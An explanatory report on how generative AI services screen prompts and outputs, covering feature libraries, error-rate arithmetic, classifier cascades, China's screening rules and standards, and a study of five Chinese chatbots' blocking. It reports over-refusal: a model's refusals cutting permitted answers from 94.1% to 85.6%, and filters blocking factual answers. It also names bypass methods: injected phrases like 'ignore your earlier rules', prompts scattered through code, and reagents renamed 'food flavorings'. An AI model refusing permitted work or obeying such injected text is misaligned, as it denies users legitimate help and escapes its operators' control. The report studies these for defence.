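# Screening prompts and outputs in generative AI services, and the libraries used to recognise illegal content

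## How prompts and outputs are checked, and what a feature library is

A generative AI service passes a user's request to a trained model and returns the model's output, such as text, code, a picture or a video. Some users ask for material that the law or the provider's rules prohibit, and a model can also produce such material without being asked. Many providers therefore use two-way screening, in which software, people or both check what users submit and what the model generates. The software recognises prohibited content using a feature library, which is a maintained collection of keywords, fingerprints of known files, reference vectors, labelled examples or written rules. Each item in the library, such as a word or a rule, is called an entry. Chinese regulations require both the screening and the library by name, while American companies do much the same under their own policies.

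### The path of a request

Suppose a user uploads a scanned laboratory handout to a chatbot and asks for a clearer version of the procedure, with any missing steps looked up on the web. The service first checks the typed text and the upload. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the manual for a screening product that Amazon's cloud division offers to developers, describes a typical order for the checks. The product compares the input with all the policies the developer has switched on, in parallel to save time. If the input violates any policy, the user gets a stock message and the service discards the model's work. Otherwise, the product checks the model's response against the policies too, and the service returns it unchanged, replaces it with a stock message or masks the sensitive parts.

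The web pages that the service fetches for the missing steps are also input, although the user never typed them. A language model reads instructions and reference material in one continuous context, so it can treat a sentence planted on a web page ("ignore your earlier rules") as a command. A check on only the user's words would miss such an attack. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, count retrieved documents and the outputs of connected tools among the routes for these attacks. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the models sold through its Azure cloud, lists "indirect attacks" hidden in documents separately from attacks in the user's prompt. The filter for indirect attacks works only if the developer embeds and formats the documents in a set way.

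The model then generates a response, though it may refuse, because developers train models to decline certain requests. No editable list controls these refusals. The external checks are separate programs that the operator can change without altering the model. Providers measure the two separately. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which documents a model family released that July, the tests for disallowed content run on the model with the external safeguards off.

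Adding a chat model's own refusals to external blocks can make a system safer, but it can also increase over-refusal, meaning the refusal or blocking of requests that the system should have answered. For its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested an image generator by replaying thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With only the external blocks on prompts and outputs, the system stayed within policy 95.5% of the time. Adding the chat model's refusals raised that to 97.1%, but the score for not refusing permitted requests fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. The balance may be different in ordinary use, because these conversations were hostile.

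If the model answers, the service then checks the output. Most chatbots stream the answer, sending it in pieces while the model is still writing. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes that developers can choose between. In the default mode, the service holds back each piece until it has been scanned, which delays the answer. In the other mode, it sends each piece immediately and scans in the background, so the user may read prohibited text before the scan detects it, and the service can then block only later pieces. This mode can't mask names or addresses because the user has already seen them.

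OpenAI describes a compromise for the two larger GPT-5.6 models. Small classifiers (trained models that score how likely content is to fall in a prohibited category) monitor the numbers the main model computes internally as it writes. If those numbers suggest harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check decides whether to resume it or block the rest.

Partial text is hard to judge. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) cites one system that buffers whole sentences and another that scores every token, the word or word fragment in which a model writes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate, from the opening of an answer, how harmful its likely continuations are. Earlier classifiers learned to mark the point at which an answer had already become unsafe.

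An application receives a different response depending on whether the service blocks the prompt or the answer. According to Microsoft's documentation, its service returns an error for a prohibited prompt, while a prohibited answer comes back empty or cut short with a code giving the reason. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the service attaches an error note to the result. A program that doesn't check for that note will show unscreened text without the developer knowing.

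A check can flag content without blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a mode that only records what the check found, which lets a developer try out a policy before enforcing it. Records also let a provider judge a user's behaviour over time. At OpenAI, accounts that cross set risk thresholds for biological, chemical or cyber misuse may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. The company can then tighten the blocking for that account, restrict some capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Businesses that resell access can attach an identifier for each end user, so that one person's conduct does not interrupt service for the others.

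### What each check has to go on

A prompt check runs before the model answers and costs little. AWS doesn't charge for the model when a check stops a prompt, but charges for both the model and the checks when a check stops an answer. The prompt check also works on the complete text. However, it has to predict the answer from the prompt, which can be difficult. The request "make this clearer" is the same whether the laboratory handout leads to a school titration or to a toxic gas.

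An output check on its own examines the answer without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past prompt checks and output checks in tests at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Attackers got past the prompt check by scattering fragments of a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and telling the model to reassemble it. They got past the output check by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless without the instruction. The remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes.

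The balance is somewhat different for images, because a service can easily hold one back until it is finished. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before the request reaches the image model, then a check on all the text and images supplied to that model, and finally a check on the finished image before the user sees it. The system also examines an uploaded photograph and the instruction together, since a harmless photograph and a mild-sounding edit can together produce a prohibited image.

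### The five kinds of library

| Library | What an entry is | Can it recognise content never seen before? |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | A word or a combination of words | Only where the new content contains the listed words |
| Hashes of known files | A short code computed from one file already judged prohibited | No, though some hashes still match altered copies |
| Reference vectors | A list of numbers that represents the meaning or appearance of one known example | Yes, if the new item lies close enough to a known one |
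| Labelled examples | A text or image marked as prohibited or permitted, from which a classifier learns | Yes, within the categories it was trained on |
| Written rules | A statement of what is prohibited, which a language model applies to each case | Yes, including new kinds of content once somebody writes the rule |

Keyword lists are the simplest and most brittle of these. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a technical overview by the US standards institute, notes that block lists deal badly with words that have both harmful and innocent meanings. Users can also get around them by putting extra characters between words or by trying phrases until one works. The advantage of a keyword list is exactness. The filter in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* applies a declared text policy exactly, even to streamed text, which no learned classifier can be guaranteed to do,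 but it cannot recognise paraphrases or take account of context.

Hashes are either cryptographic or perceptual. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single detail of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone compresses or brightens an image, but NIST points out that two different images will occasionally get matching hashes. Both kinds work much better on uploads of known material than on the output of an image generator, which is usually new.

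A keyword filter consults its library, a list of terms, at every request, so an operator can find the entry that caused a wrong match and delete it. A classifier's library is a set of examples that it uses only during training. Adding an example therefore changes nothing until the next training run, and nobody can trace a block to a single example. New categories are slow to add for the same reason. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on fixed categories need retraining or relabelling before they can cover another one. Written rules avoid much of this delay if the model applying them can follow a rule it did not meet in training. The slower of the two monitors on GPT-5.6 comes close to this type. It is a reasoning model that places each response within OpenAI's written taxonomy of threats and blocks the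 high-risk ones.

Vectors, perceptual hashes and classifiers all produce a distance or a score, so somebody must choose a threshold, the value at which the check flags content. Even an excellent library can have a badly chosen threshold. Customers of a screening service may not control the library. AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its filters and advises customers to keep testing whether the results still suit them.

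### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how well a check performs. Recall is the share of prohibited content that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of permitted content that it flags, and each such flag is a false positive. Precision is the share of flagged content that is prohibited. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly because the first is a share of permitted content and the second is a share of flagged content.

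Suppose a hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is prohibited, so 1,000 are prohibited and 9,999,000 are permitted. A check with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05% would flag 950 prohibited exchanges and about 5,000 permitted ones. Its precision would be 950 out of 5,950, or about 16%. If the false positive rate were 0.38%, the check would flag the same 950 prohibited exchanges but about 38,000 permitted ones, and precision would fall to about 2.4%.

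The assumed rarity is plausible. Before releasing the largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI had it answer the last turn of past ChatGPT conversations and graded the results by machine. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy. The two error rates are the figures that Cunningham and colleagues give for Anthropic's newer classifier system (0.05%) and for a predecessor (0.38%). However, both figures are flag rates, which measure the share of all traffic flagged without separating right flags from wrong ones. If the invented service flagged 0.05% of all traffic, 950 of its 5,000 flags would be right and precision would be 19%. Treating the flag rate as an error rate makes little difference here because nearly all the traffic is permitted.

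In general, if p is the share of traffic that is prohibited, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is very small, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of f to p. For half of the flags in the example to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one permitted exchange in 10,500. The same check with a false positive rate of 0.05% would reach 95% precision if 1 in 100 exchanges were prohibited.

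Scores on test sets can therefore mislead. On a test set that is half prohibited and half permitted, the check with the 0.38% rate would have a precision of 99.6%. Accuracy is an even worse guide, since a check that never flags anything would be right 99.99% of the time on the invented traffic. Akinrele and Gowda point out that harmless prompts dominate real use, so even a modest false positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. They evaluate detectors at fixed low false positive rates. NIST describes the same way of reporting results for detectors of AI-generated content, which is to fix the false positive rate at, for example, 0.01% and state the recall at that rate.

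The harm done by a precision of 16% depends on what the service does after a flag. If it only withholds an answer, it wrongly blocks about 1 permitted exchange in 2,000, and many of those users will rephrase and continue. If it sends each flagged case to a reviewer or counts it towards a suspension, about five in six of those cases involve someone who did nothing prohibited.

### Two checks on the same exchange

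Screening both prompts and outputs gives a service at least two chances to catch prohibited content, and the calculated benefit looks large if the checks' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Suppose each check has recall r and false positive rate f. If the service blocks when either check fires, a prohibited exchange gets through only if both miss it, so recall rises to 1 − (1 − r)². The false positive rate rises to 1 − (1 − f)², which is almost exactly 2f when f is small. If the service blocks only when both fire, recall is r² and the false positive rate is f². For the invented service, with r at 95% and f at 0.05%, the results are as follows.

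| Rule | Prohibited exchanges caught, of 1,000 | Permitted exchanges blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| Block if either fires | about 998 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| Block only if both fire | about 903 | 2 or 3 | 99.7% |

The bottom row is too optimistic because the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. If one check flags a chemistry teacher's question, the other very likely will too. A request disguised well enough to pass the prompt check also tends to produce an answer disguised in the same way, which the output check may then miss. If the two checks always made the same mistakes, using both would be no more accurate than using one.

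OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5.6 monitors indicate the size of the effect. On a deliberately difficult set of biology cases, recall was 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on generated answers and 94.8% overall. For cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. The card does not define "overall". If it means that at least one check flagged the case, overall recall would have been about 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity had the two checks' errors been independent. Under that definition, the output check caught less than a quarter of the cybersecurity cases that the prompt check missed, although it caught about four fifths of the whole set.

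Checks tend to make the same mistakes when they share training examples, an underlying model or a mistaken idea of which content is prohibited, so it helps to combine different kinds of detector. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifiers built on separate language models with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the internal activity of the model it guards. The two language-model classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of the larger classifier. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing it with the other language-model classifier. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the gain seems to come from the probe using different information. OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its biology classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

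Blocking only when two checks agree also saves computing time, because the second check need not run on anything the first has cleared. This arrangement, in which a check that needs little computation runs on all traffic and a more accurate one runs on whatever the first flags, is called a cascade. In Anthropic's version, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system as a whole flags 0.05%. Because the first stage escalates exchanges rather than refusing them, its false alarms use extra computing time but users don't notice them.

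This works because prohibited exchanges make up a larger share of the traffic that reaches the second stage. Suppose the first stage of the invented service passes on 550,000 exchanges a day, including 990 of the 1,000 prohibited ones. About 1 in 560 of these exchanges is prohibited, some eighteen times the original share. The second stage can wrongly block 0.9% of the permitted exchanges it receives and still make only about 5,000 wrong blocks a day, while a single check on all traffic would have to keep that rate to 0.05%. The second stage's task is harder than these rates suggest, because the permitted exchanges that reach it are the ones that most resemble prohibited ones.

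Cascades differ in how much their early stages can decide without a later check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes one with a pattern filter, then a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, then a larger model on a graphics chip. Each stage can block, allow or escalate, and it escalates when its confidence is within 0.15 of its decision boundary. Letting early stages block as well as allow saves more computing, but a confident mistake at an early stage is not corrected because no later stage checks it. Even if the first stage never blocks, anything it clears gets no further check, so the cascade's overall recall cannot exceed that of the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold in an earlier two-stage version of their system low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected, and accepted that about a tenth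 of all traffic would go on to the second stage.

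## China's legal duty to review inputs and outputs

In mainland China, the Deep Synthesis Provisions have required providers to screen both prompts and outputs since 10 January 2023. The government adopted the Provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They contain many rules on faked faces and voices, but "deep synthesis" covers the use of algorithms to generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes more generally, and the definition lists question-and-answer dialogue as an example.

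### Article 10 and its drafting

Article 10 of China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) requires providers to use "technical measures or manual methods" to review both what users input and what the system generates. The quotation is from the English version in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Because of the "or", the article allows a provider to comply with software alone, without a person looking at a match.

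Providers must also build and maintain a feature library (特征库 in Chinese, "pool of characteristics" in this translation) for recognising illegal and unhealthy information, a regulatory category that includes content judged harmful but not always unlawful. They must improve their standards, rules and procedures for adding entries, and store the related network logs. The state sets the categories, and each provider chooses the entries. The article does not list prohibited words, name anyone who must approve entries, or set a procedure for removing entries that cause wrong matches.

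A provider that finds illegal or unhealthy information must deal with it, keep records and promptly report it to the authorities. The article sets no minimum seriousness, so on a literal reading a provider would have to report even a single vulgar prompt. The provider must also act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through phone numbers or identity cards, so a provider can usually connect a flagged prompt with a named person.

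The reporting duty was a late addition. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), a translation of the January 2022 draft, already has the two-way review, the library, the rules for entries and the measures against users. It has no general duty to report illegal content, and its Article 10 does not mention logs, although other articles required providers to keep logs for tracing generated content and to inform the authorities about false information. Two further changes made the final text somewhat looser:

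- The draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations that no other law covered. The final text refers to the penalties in other laws and asks for heavier ones where the consequences are serious.
- The draft counted companies that provide technical support as providers. The final text defines them separately and leaves them out of Article 10, so a company that only supplies a model for someone else's app has no direct duty under that article to screen the app's traffic.

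Article 12 requires providers to set up a convenient channel for user appeals and for complaints, publish the procedure and its time limits, and reply. Providers choose the time limits and judge the appeals themselves. If a provider finds that a keyword blocked something by mistake, neither article requires it to correct the library.

Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model through further training or similar steps, and report to the authorities. The Measures do not mention a feature library, so the duty to keep one still comes from the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with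 the regulator. The first 11 providers passed this process on 31 August 2023, according to Conventus Law's legal commentary *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

### How the duty acquired numbers

Article 10 sets no minimum size for the library. In an October 2023 draft, National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, called for at least 10,000 keywords and, according to Conventus Law, advised keeping each one to ten Chinese characters or five words of another language. The committee dropped the length limit from the final version, a technical document called TC260-003, which it released in February 2024. According to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers should assess themselves against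 the document and submit the report when they file. If the report is prepared in-house, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legality must sign it.

China then turned much of this material into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued in April 2025 and effective from 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) provides an English text. Companies subject to the standard helped to write it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

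Both documents use the same 31 types of risk. The last two columns below give the minimum number of entries for the keyword library and for the main bank of test questions.

| Group | Risks | What it contains | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion; harm to national security or image; separatism; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content | 200 | 50 |
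| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition; other | None | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information; other | None | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Seriously inaccurate answers; answers that are no help | None | 20 |

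The keyword library needs at least 10,000 entries in total, but the minimums for each risk account for only a quarter of them:

8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500.

A provider can divide the other 7,500 keywords among the categories as it likes. It could have 7,700 for violence and pornography and only the minimum for everything else. Privacy and copyright need no keywords, which is reasonable, since a word list can hardly recognise a breach of either. The minimums for the catch-all categories are harder to defend, because a provider must find 200 keywords for "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" and 100 for other kinds of discrimination.

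The total is a weak measure of quality, because a few hundred words with enough spelling variants would reach 10,000. The provider should update the library at least once a week, but adding one word would count. The standard does not require providers to test new entries on ordinary traffic before using them, or to review old ones.

The figures may also not be strictly binding. TC260-003 uses "shall" when it requires a library to be comprehensive, representative and updated in a timely way, but "should" for the figures of 10,000, 200 and 100 and the weekly interval. It treats "should" provisions as recommendations that cannot affect the overall result of an assessment. A provider with 6,000 keywords could therefore have reported full compliance if it could argue that they were comprehensive.

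The 2025 standard moved the figures into an appendix marked "for reference". CSET's English version of that appendix uses "shall" in one of the keyword minimums, but the official Chinese text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has no word of obligation there and introduces the figures as "key points". The "T" in GB/T also marks a recommended standard. A provider that needs to file would still be unwise to ignore the figures, because the standard's introduction lists filing and testing among its purposes, and Conventus Law notes that the authorities may ask for changes to an assessment. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

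### The test banks

A provider also prepares three banks of test questions and should update each at least once a month.

The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The provider draws at least 1,000 of them for people to grade and at least 1,000 for software to grade. In each test, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all the risks. The 90% figure also appears in the main text of the standard, so it is more authoritative than the keyword figures.

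A second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 20 or more for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.

The third bank tests for over-refusal. It has at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, and the model may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more. The questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A wrong answer on many of these subjects would count as a violation. But a provider can't pass by having its model decline everything about Chinese history or politics, and the model's answers in the main test have to be acceptable to the state.

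The 95% and 5% limits, which were mandatory in the main text of TC260-003, appear only in the reference appendix of the 2025 standard. Its main text instead requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain prohibited content, and to answer all other questions.

A sample of 300 questions cannot establish very much about a service near the limit. Suppose a service's true over-refusal rate is 6%. It would refuse 18 of 300 on average, but it passes if it refuses 15 or fewer. If X is the number refused and the questions are independent draws from a much larger set, then

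P(X ≤ 15) = Σ C(300, k) × 0.06^k × 0.94^(300−k), summed from k = 0 to 15, ≈ 0.28.

The service would pass more than a quarter of the time. The same calculation for other rates gives the following.

| True over-refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 98% |
| 4% | 85% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 6% | 28% |
| 8% | 3% |

The test will usually catch a service that refuses 8% of legitimate questions. Between 4% and 6%, the result depends heavily on chance, and a service that refuses 4%, which is within the limit, still fails about one time in seven. Cutting the chance that a service refusing 6% passes to 5% would take roughly 1,600 questions, more than three times the minimum size of the whole bank. The 95% refusal test has the same weakness, since a model that refuses 94% of the questions it should refuse also passes 28% of the time. The main test is somewhat more reliable because it uses 1,000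 questions. A model with 11% unacceptable answers would pass one such test about 17% of the time.

Those figures assume one attempt, but the standard doesn't limit the number of attempts. A provider whose service has a true rate of 6% could draw three fresh samples, report the best one, and have about a 63% chance of passing (1 − 0.72³).

The provider writes the questions, which may be a bigger problem than sampling error. The over-refusal rate will depend heavily on whether, for example, twenty questions about Chinese geography cover rivers or disputed borders. The standard also does not require questions that are new to the model. Its section on training suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not require a separate set for the retest. A model can therefore do well on questions it has already been trained on but badly on those that users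 word themselves.

### What the tests leave out

None of these pass marks measures the filter that users encounter. A note in the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, and the 90% mark applies to that content. Up to one in ten answers in the main test can therefore be unacceptable before any filter acts, and there is no figure for how many of those the filter must catch. The refusal marks likewise apply to the model's own refusals.

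Testing the raw model is sensible, and OpenAI does it too, but it also publishes recall figures for some of its monitors. The Chinese standard has no equivalent, and it sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate for the keyword library. A provider could therefore pass every test with a model that answers well, then add an input filter that blocks half of all questions about Chinese history.

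The appendix also lists the keyword library among the preparations for an assessment, and the software-graded test can use keywords to judge the model's answers. Missing prohibited content raises the model's score and matching innocent words lowers it, so a provider has some reason to grade with a narrow library, although the test with human graders limits what it can gain. For the live filter, a broad library is safer for the provider, because missing prohibited content can bring a penalty, while wrongly blocking content breaches no numerical limit.

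Section 6.5, in the main text of the standard, requires providers to check user input live with keywords, classifiers or other means. Section 6.7 sets a matching requirement for outputs, but only for models that run on a phone or another device. The device must have a security module that reviews generated content with a keyword library or similar technology, keeps logs and updates the library when the device is online. The drafters probably spelled this out because the provider's servers may never see what such a model produces. Cloud services must also review their outputs under Article 10, but the standard does not describe how.

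False positives on prompts can lead providers to suspend users wrongly. Under TC260-003, providers were to take measures such as suspension when someone entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day. Suppose a user sends 100 permitted prompts in a day and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, with independent errors. The chance of five or more false flags is about 0.3%. For a historian whose subject overlaps with the keyword list, the false positive rate might be 5%, which would raise that chance to about 56%. The 2025 standard removed the fixed numbers. Providers now choose their own limits and must publish them, so the risk of wrongful suspension may be lower or higher than before, depending on the provider.

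TC260-003 also required an input check in every conversation, to steer the model towards "positive" content. The 2025 text omits that instruction.

The standard mostly gives people work other than deciding individual cases. A provider must employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service, and their duties include following national policy and analysing complaints. Human review is strictest for the labelled examples used to make a model's answers safer. At least one reviewer who didn't label the example must approve it. The standard has no similar rule for new keywords, although a bad keyword can start blocking users the day it is added.

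### Training data and the rules of 2026

The 2024 draft of a companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, would have given the keyword figures a stronger status. CSET's translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), includes an appendix on keyword libraries marked "normative", meaning that it forms part of the requirements. In that appendix, the total of 10,000 keywords and the weekly update were still recommendations, but the minimums of 200 and 100 keywords per risk were mandatory.

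The final text, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), has no such appendix. It requires a keyword library for text data, with no minimum size or update interval, and separate tools such as keyword libraries and classifiers for each language in the data. It also calls for a library of "ambiguity relations" (歧义关系库), a term it does not define. Such a library would presumably help to separate the innocent and prohibited senses of a word, which the keyword rules in GB/T 45654 do not address. These requirements apply to filtering data before training, so the companion standard does not make a minimum library size binding for live filters. It is also a recommended standard.

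The new rules of 2026 mostly address other matters. The most relevant took effect on 15 July and cover only services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. An ordinary chatbot for work or study falls outside them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes their content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users. Ten government departments also issued measures on ethics review in April, according to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. The Deep Synthesis Provisions remain in place, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) includes them in its survey of the main rules.

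An opinion from the Supreme People's Court may matter more for screening. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software. Showing harm is therefore not enough to establish liability, which also depends on whether the provider was at fault. If courts consider screening when they judge fault, a provider's library, logs and test results could become evidence, even where the standard that calls for them is only a recommendation.

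### Aims, objections and enforcement

The stated aims of the Deep Synthesis Provisions are to promote socialist core values, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. When the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the draft, it argued that criminals were using the technology to spread illegal information, damage reputations and commit fraud by impersonation. In the same explanation, which DigiChina reproduces in Chinese, the regulator also cited Communist Party instructions to build a comprehensive system for governing the internet.

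The main objection is that the same screening also serves political censorship. CSET observes that several of the 31 risks, such as the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised abroad, while the guidance on questions about China's political system and history reflects a tightly censored internet. In its note on the training-data draft, CSET writes that safety in that document includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering depictions of China. The keyword minimums partly support the objection. At least 600 of the 2,500 entries assigned to particular risks must concern subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism or threats to stability. The first group also includes terrorism and pornography, which many providers elsewhere screen for too.

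The other objection is that the categories are vague, and it would apply even if they were uncontroversial. TC260-003 takes its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from older rules on online content, which list 11 illegal types and 9 unhealthy ones. The unhealthy types include hyped gossip, "improper comment" on disasters, kitsch, and anything else that adversely affects the "network ecology". Conventus Law points out that the boundaries are hard to draw and that providers could become too cautious or too relaxed. The filter seems more likely to be too cautious, given the possible consequences of missing an item. The older list also doesn't exactly match the 31 risks. For example, exaggerated headlines are unhealthy under the older rules but have no category of their own among the 31.

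Enforcement has increased, though much of it concerns other duties. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's increase to the requirement to label AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. Screening was part of a national campaign that Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September. According to the regulator, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Their targets included false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

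The campaign also affected the libraries. Authorities in Beijing told platforms to improve their detection of new variants of banned material. Large platforms such as Douyin and Weibo expanded their databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations. The 10,000-keyword rule does not cover feature libraries of this kind. The companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and outputs. Xinhua, the state news agency, gives only the regulator's account. Its totals combine social media with AI services, and it reports no figures for wrongful removals or successful appeals.

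## How five Chinese chatbots block prompts and answers

Article 10 leaves the method of screening to the provider. The most detailed public evidence of what providers do comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It covers Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

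The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to compile 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed all 240 queries into each chatbot's website, with web search available and a new chat for every query. It ran the set five times, for a total of 1,200 chats per service.

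The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers, so they could compare the text that arrived with the text on the screen and work out where a block had occurred. This is often unclear from the screen alone. DeepSeek's notice for a blocked prompt, for example, has no warning to distinguish it from a blocked answer or the model's own refusal.

### Where the blocks occurred

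| Point of the block | Services | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, before any search or answer | All five, but Baidu-Chat only once | A short apology, a suggestion to change the subject or, on Qwen, a "content security warning" about the input |
| After the service chose its search terms, before any results arrived | Baidu-Chat | No search results and no answer |
| After the search results arrived, before the answer began | Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi | A refusal or error in place of an answer |
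| The answer, during or after writing | All five | On DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, an error notice, sometimes after the text had appeared briefly; on Doubao, an answer that broke off with a stock apology; on Baidu-Chat, only the opening of the answer, sometimes a word or two |

Baidu-Chat and Qwen sometimes left a complete answer on the screen and added a warning instead of blocking it. Doubao's servers attached a risk code from 0 to 13 to each exchange, and every blocked exchange had code 1, 5, 6 or 13. The other codes may stand for milder measures, but their meanings don't appear in the traffic.

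The services differed widely in how much they blocked. The third column below is calculated from the study's counts of individual blocks, and the figures for Qwen and Doubao are estimated from the proportions the study reports.

| Service | Queries blocked at least once, of 240 | Share of all 1,200 chats blocked | Most common block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 42% | Answer (79% of its blocks) |
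| Kimi | 117 | 32% | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 19% | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | about 19% | Prompt (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | about 5% | Prompt (89%) |

Baidu-Chat blocked more than three quarters of the queries at least once, but more than half of its chats were not blocked. The table leaves out refusals written by the model itself, so Doubao may have refused more queries than its low count suggests. Asking in English did little to avoid blocking. Baidu-Chat blocked 59 of the 80 questions in English and 61 in simplified Chinese. Qwen had the largest gap, blocking 16 in English and 24 in simplified Chinese.

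### Why prompt blocks repeated and answer blocks did not

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a prompt, it almost always blocked the same prompt in all five runs. The text was identical each time, so a fixed rule would give the same result. Answers vary because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A prohibited term may appear in one answer to a question and not in the next, and only 29 of 349 output-blocked queries were blocked in all five runs. (The 349 must count a query once for each service that blocked it, since there were only 240 queries.)

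The study's totals imply roughly 800 blocked answers, or about 2.3 for each of the 349 queries. If all of them had the same chance of a block in each run, that chance would be about 44%, and the number blocked every time would be

349 × 0.44⁵ / (1 − 0.56⁵) ≈ 6.

The actual figure of 29 suggests that a few questions almost always draw out a prohibited term, while most do so only occasionally.

"Who is the leader of China?" is one of the questions that reliably trigger blocking. DeepSeek blocked its own answer in at least four of the five runs in each language, because a correct answer contains the name Xi Jinping. Qwen wrote that Xi was the leader and president, with significant influence through his position in the Communist Party, but the user saw a notice about a connection problem and a warning that the output might contain "inappropriate content". Kimi blocked the question in simplified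 Chinese but not in traditional Chinese.

Chinese state media print Xi's name every day, so these blocks look like false positives even by the government's own standards. A filter that matches the name blocks factual sentences as well as insults. A provider may still prefer to block factual answers, since an insult to Xi could bring a penalty and the national standard's 5% limit on over-refusal doesn't cover the filter.

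### Blocking an answer that has already left the server

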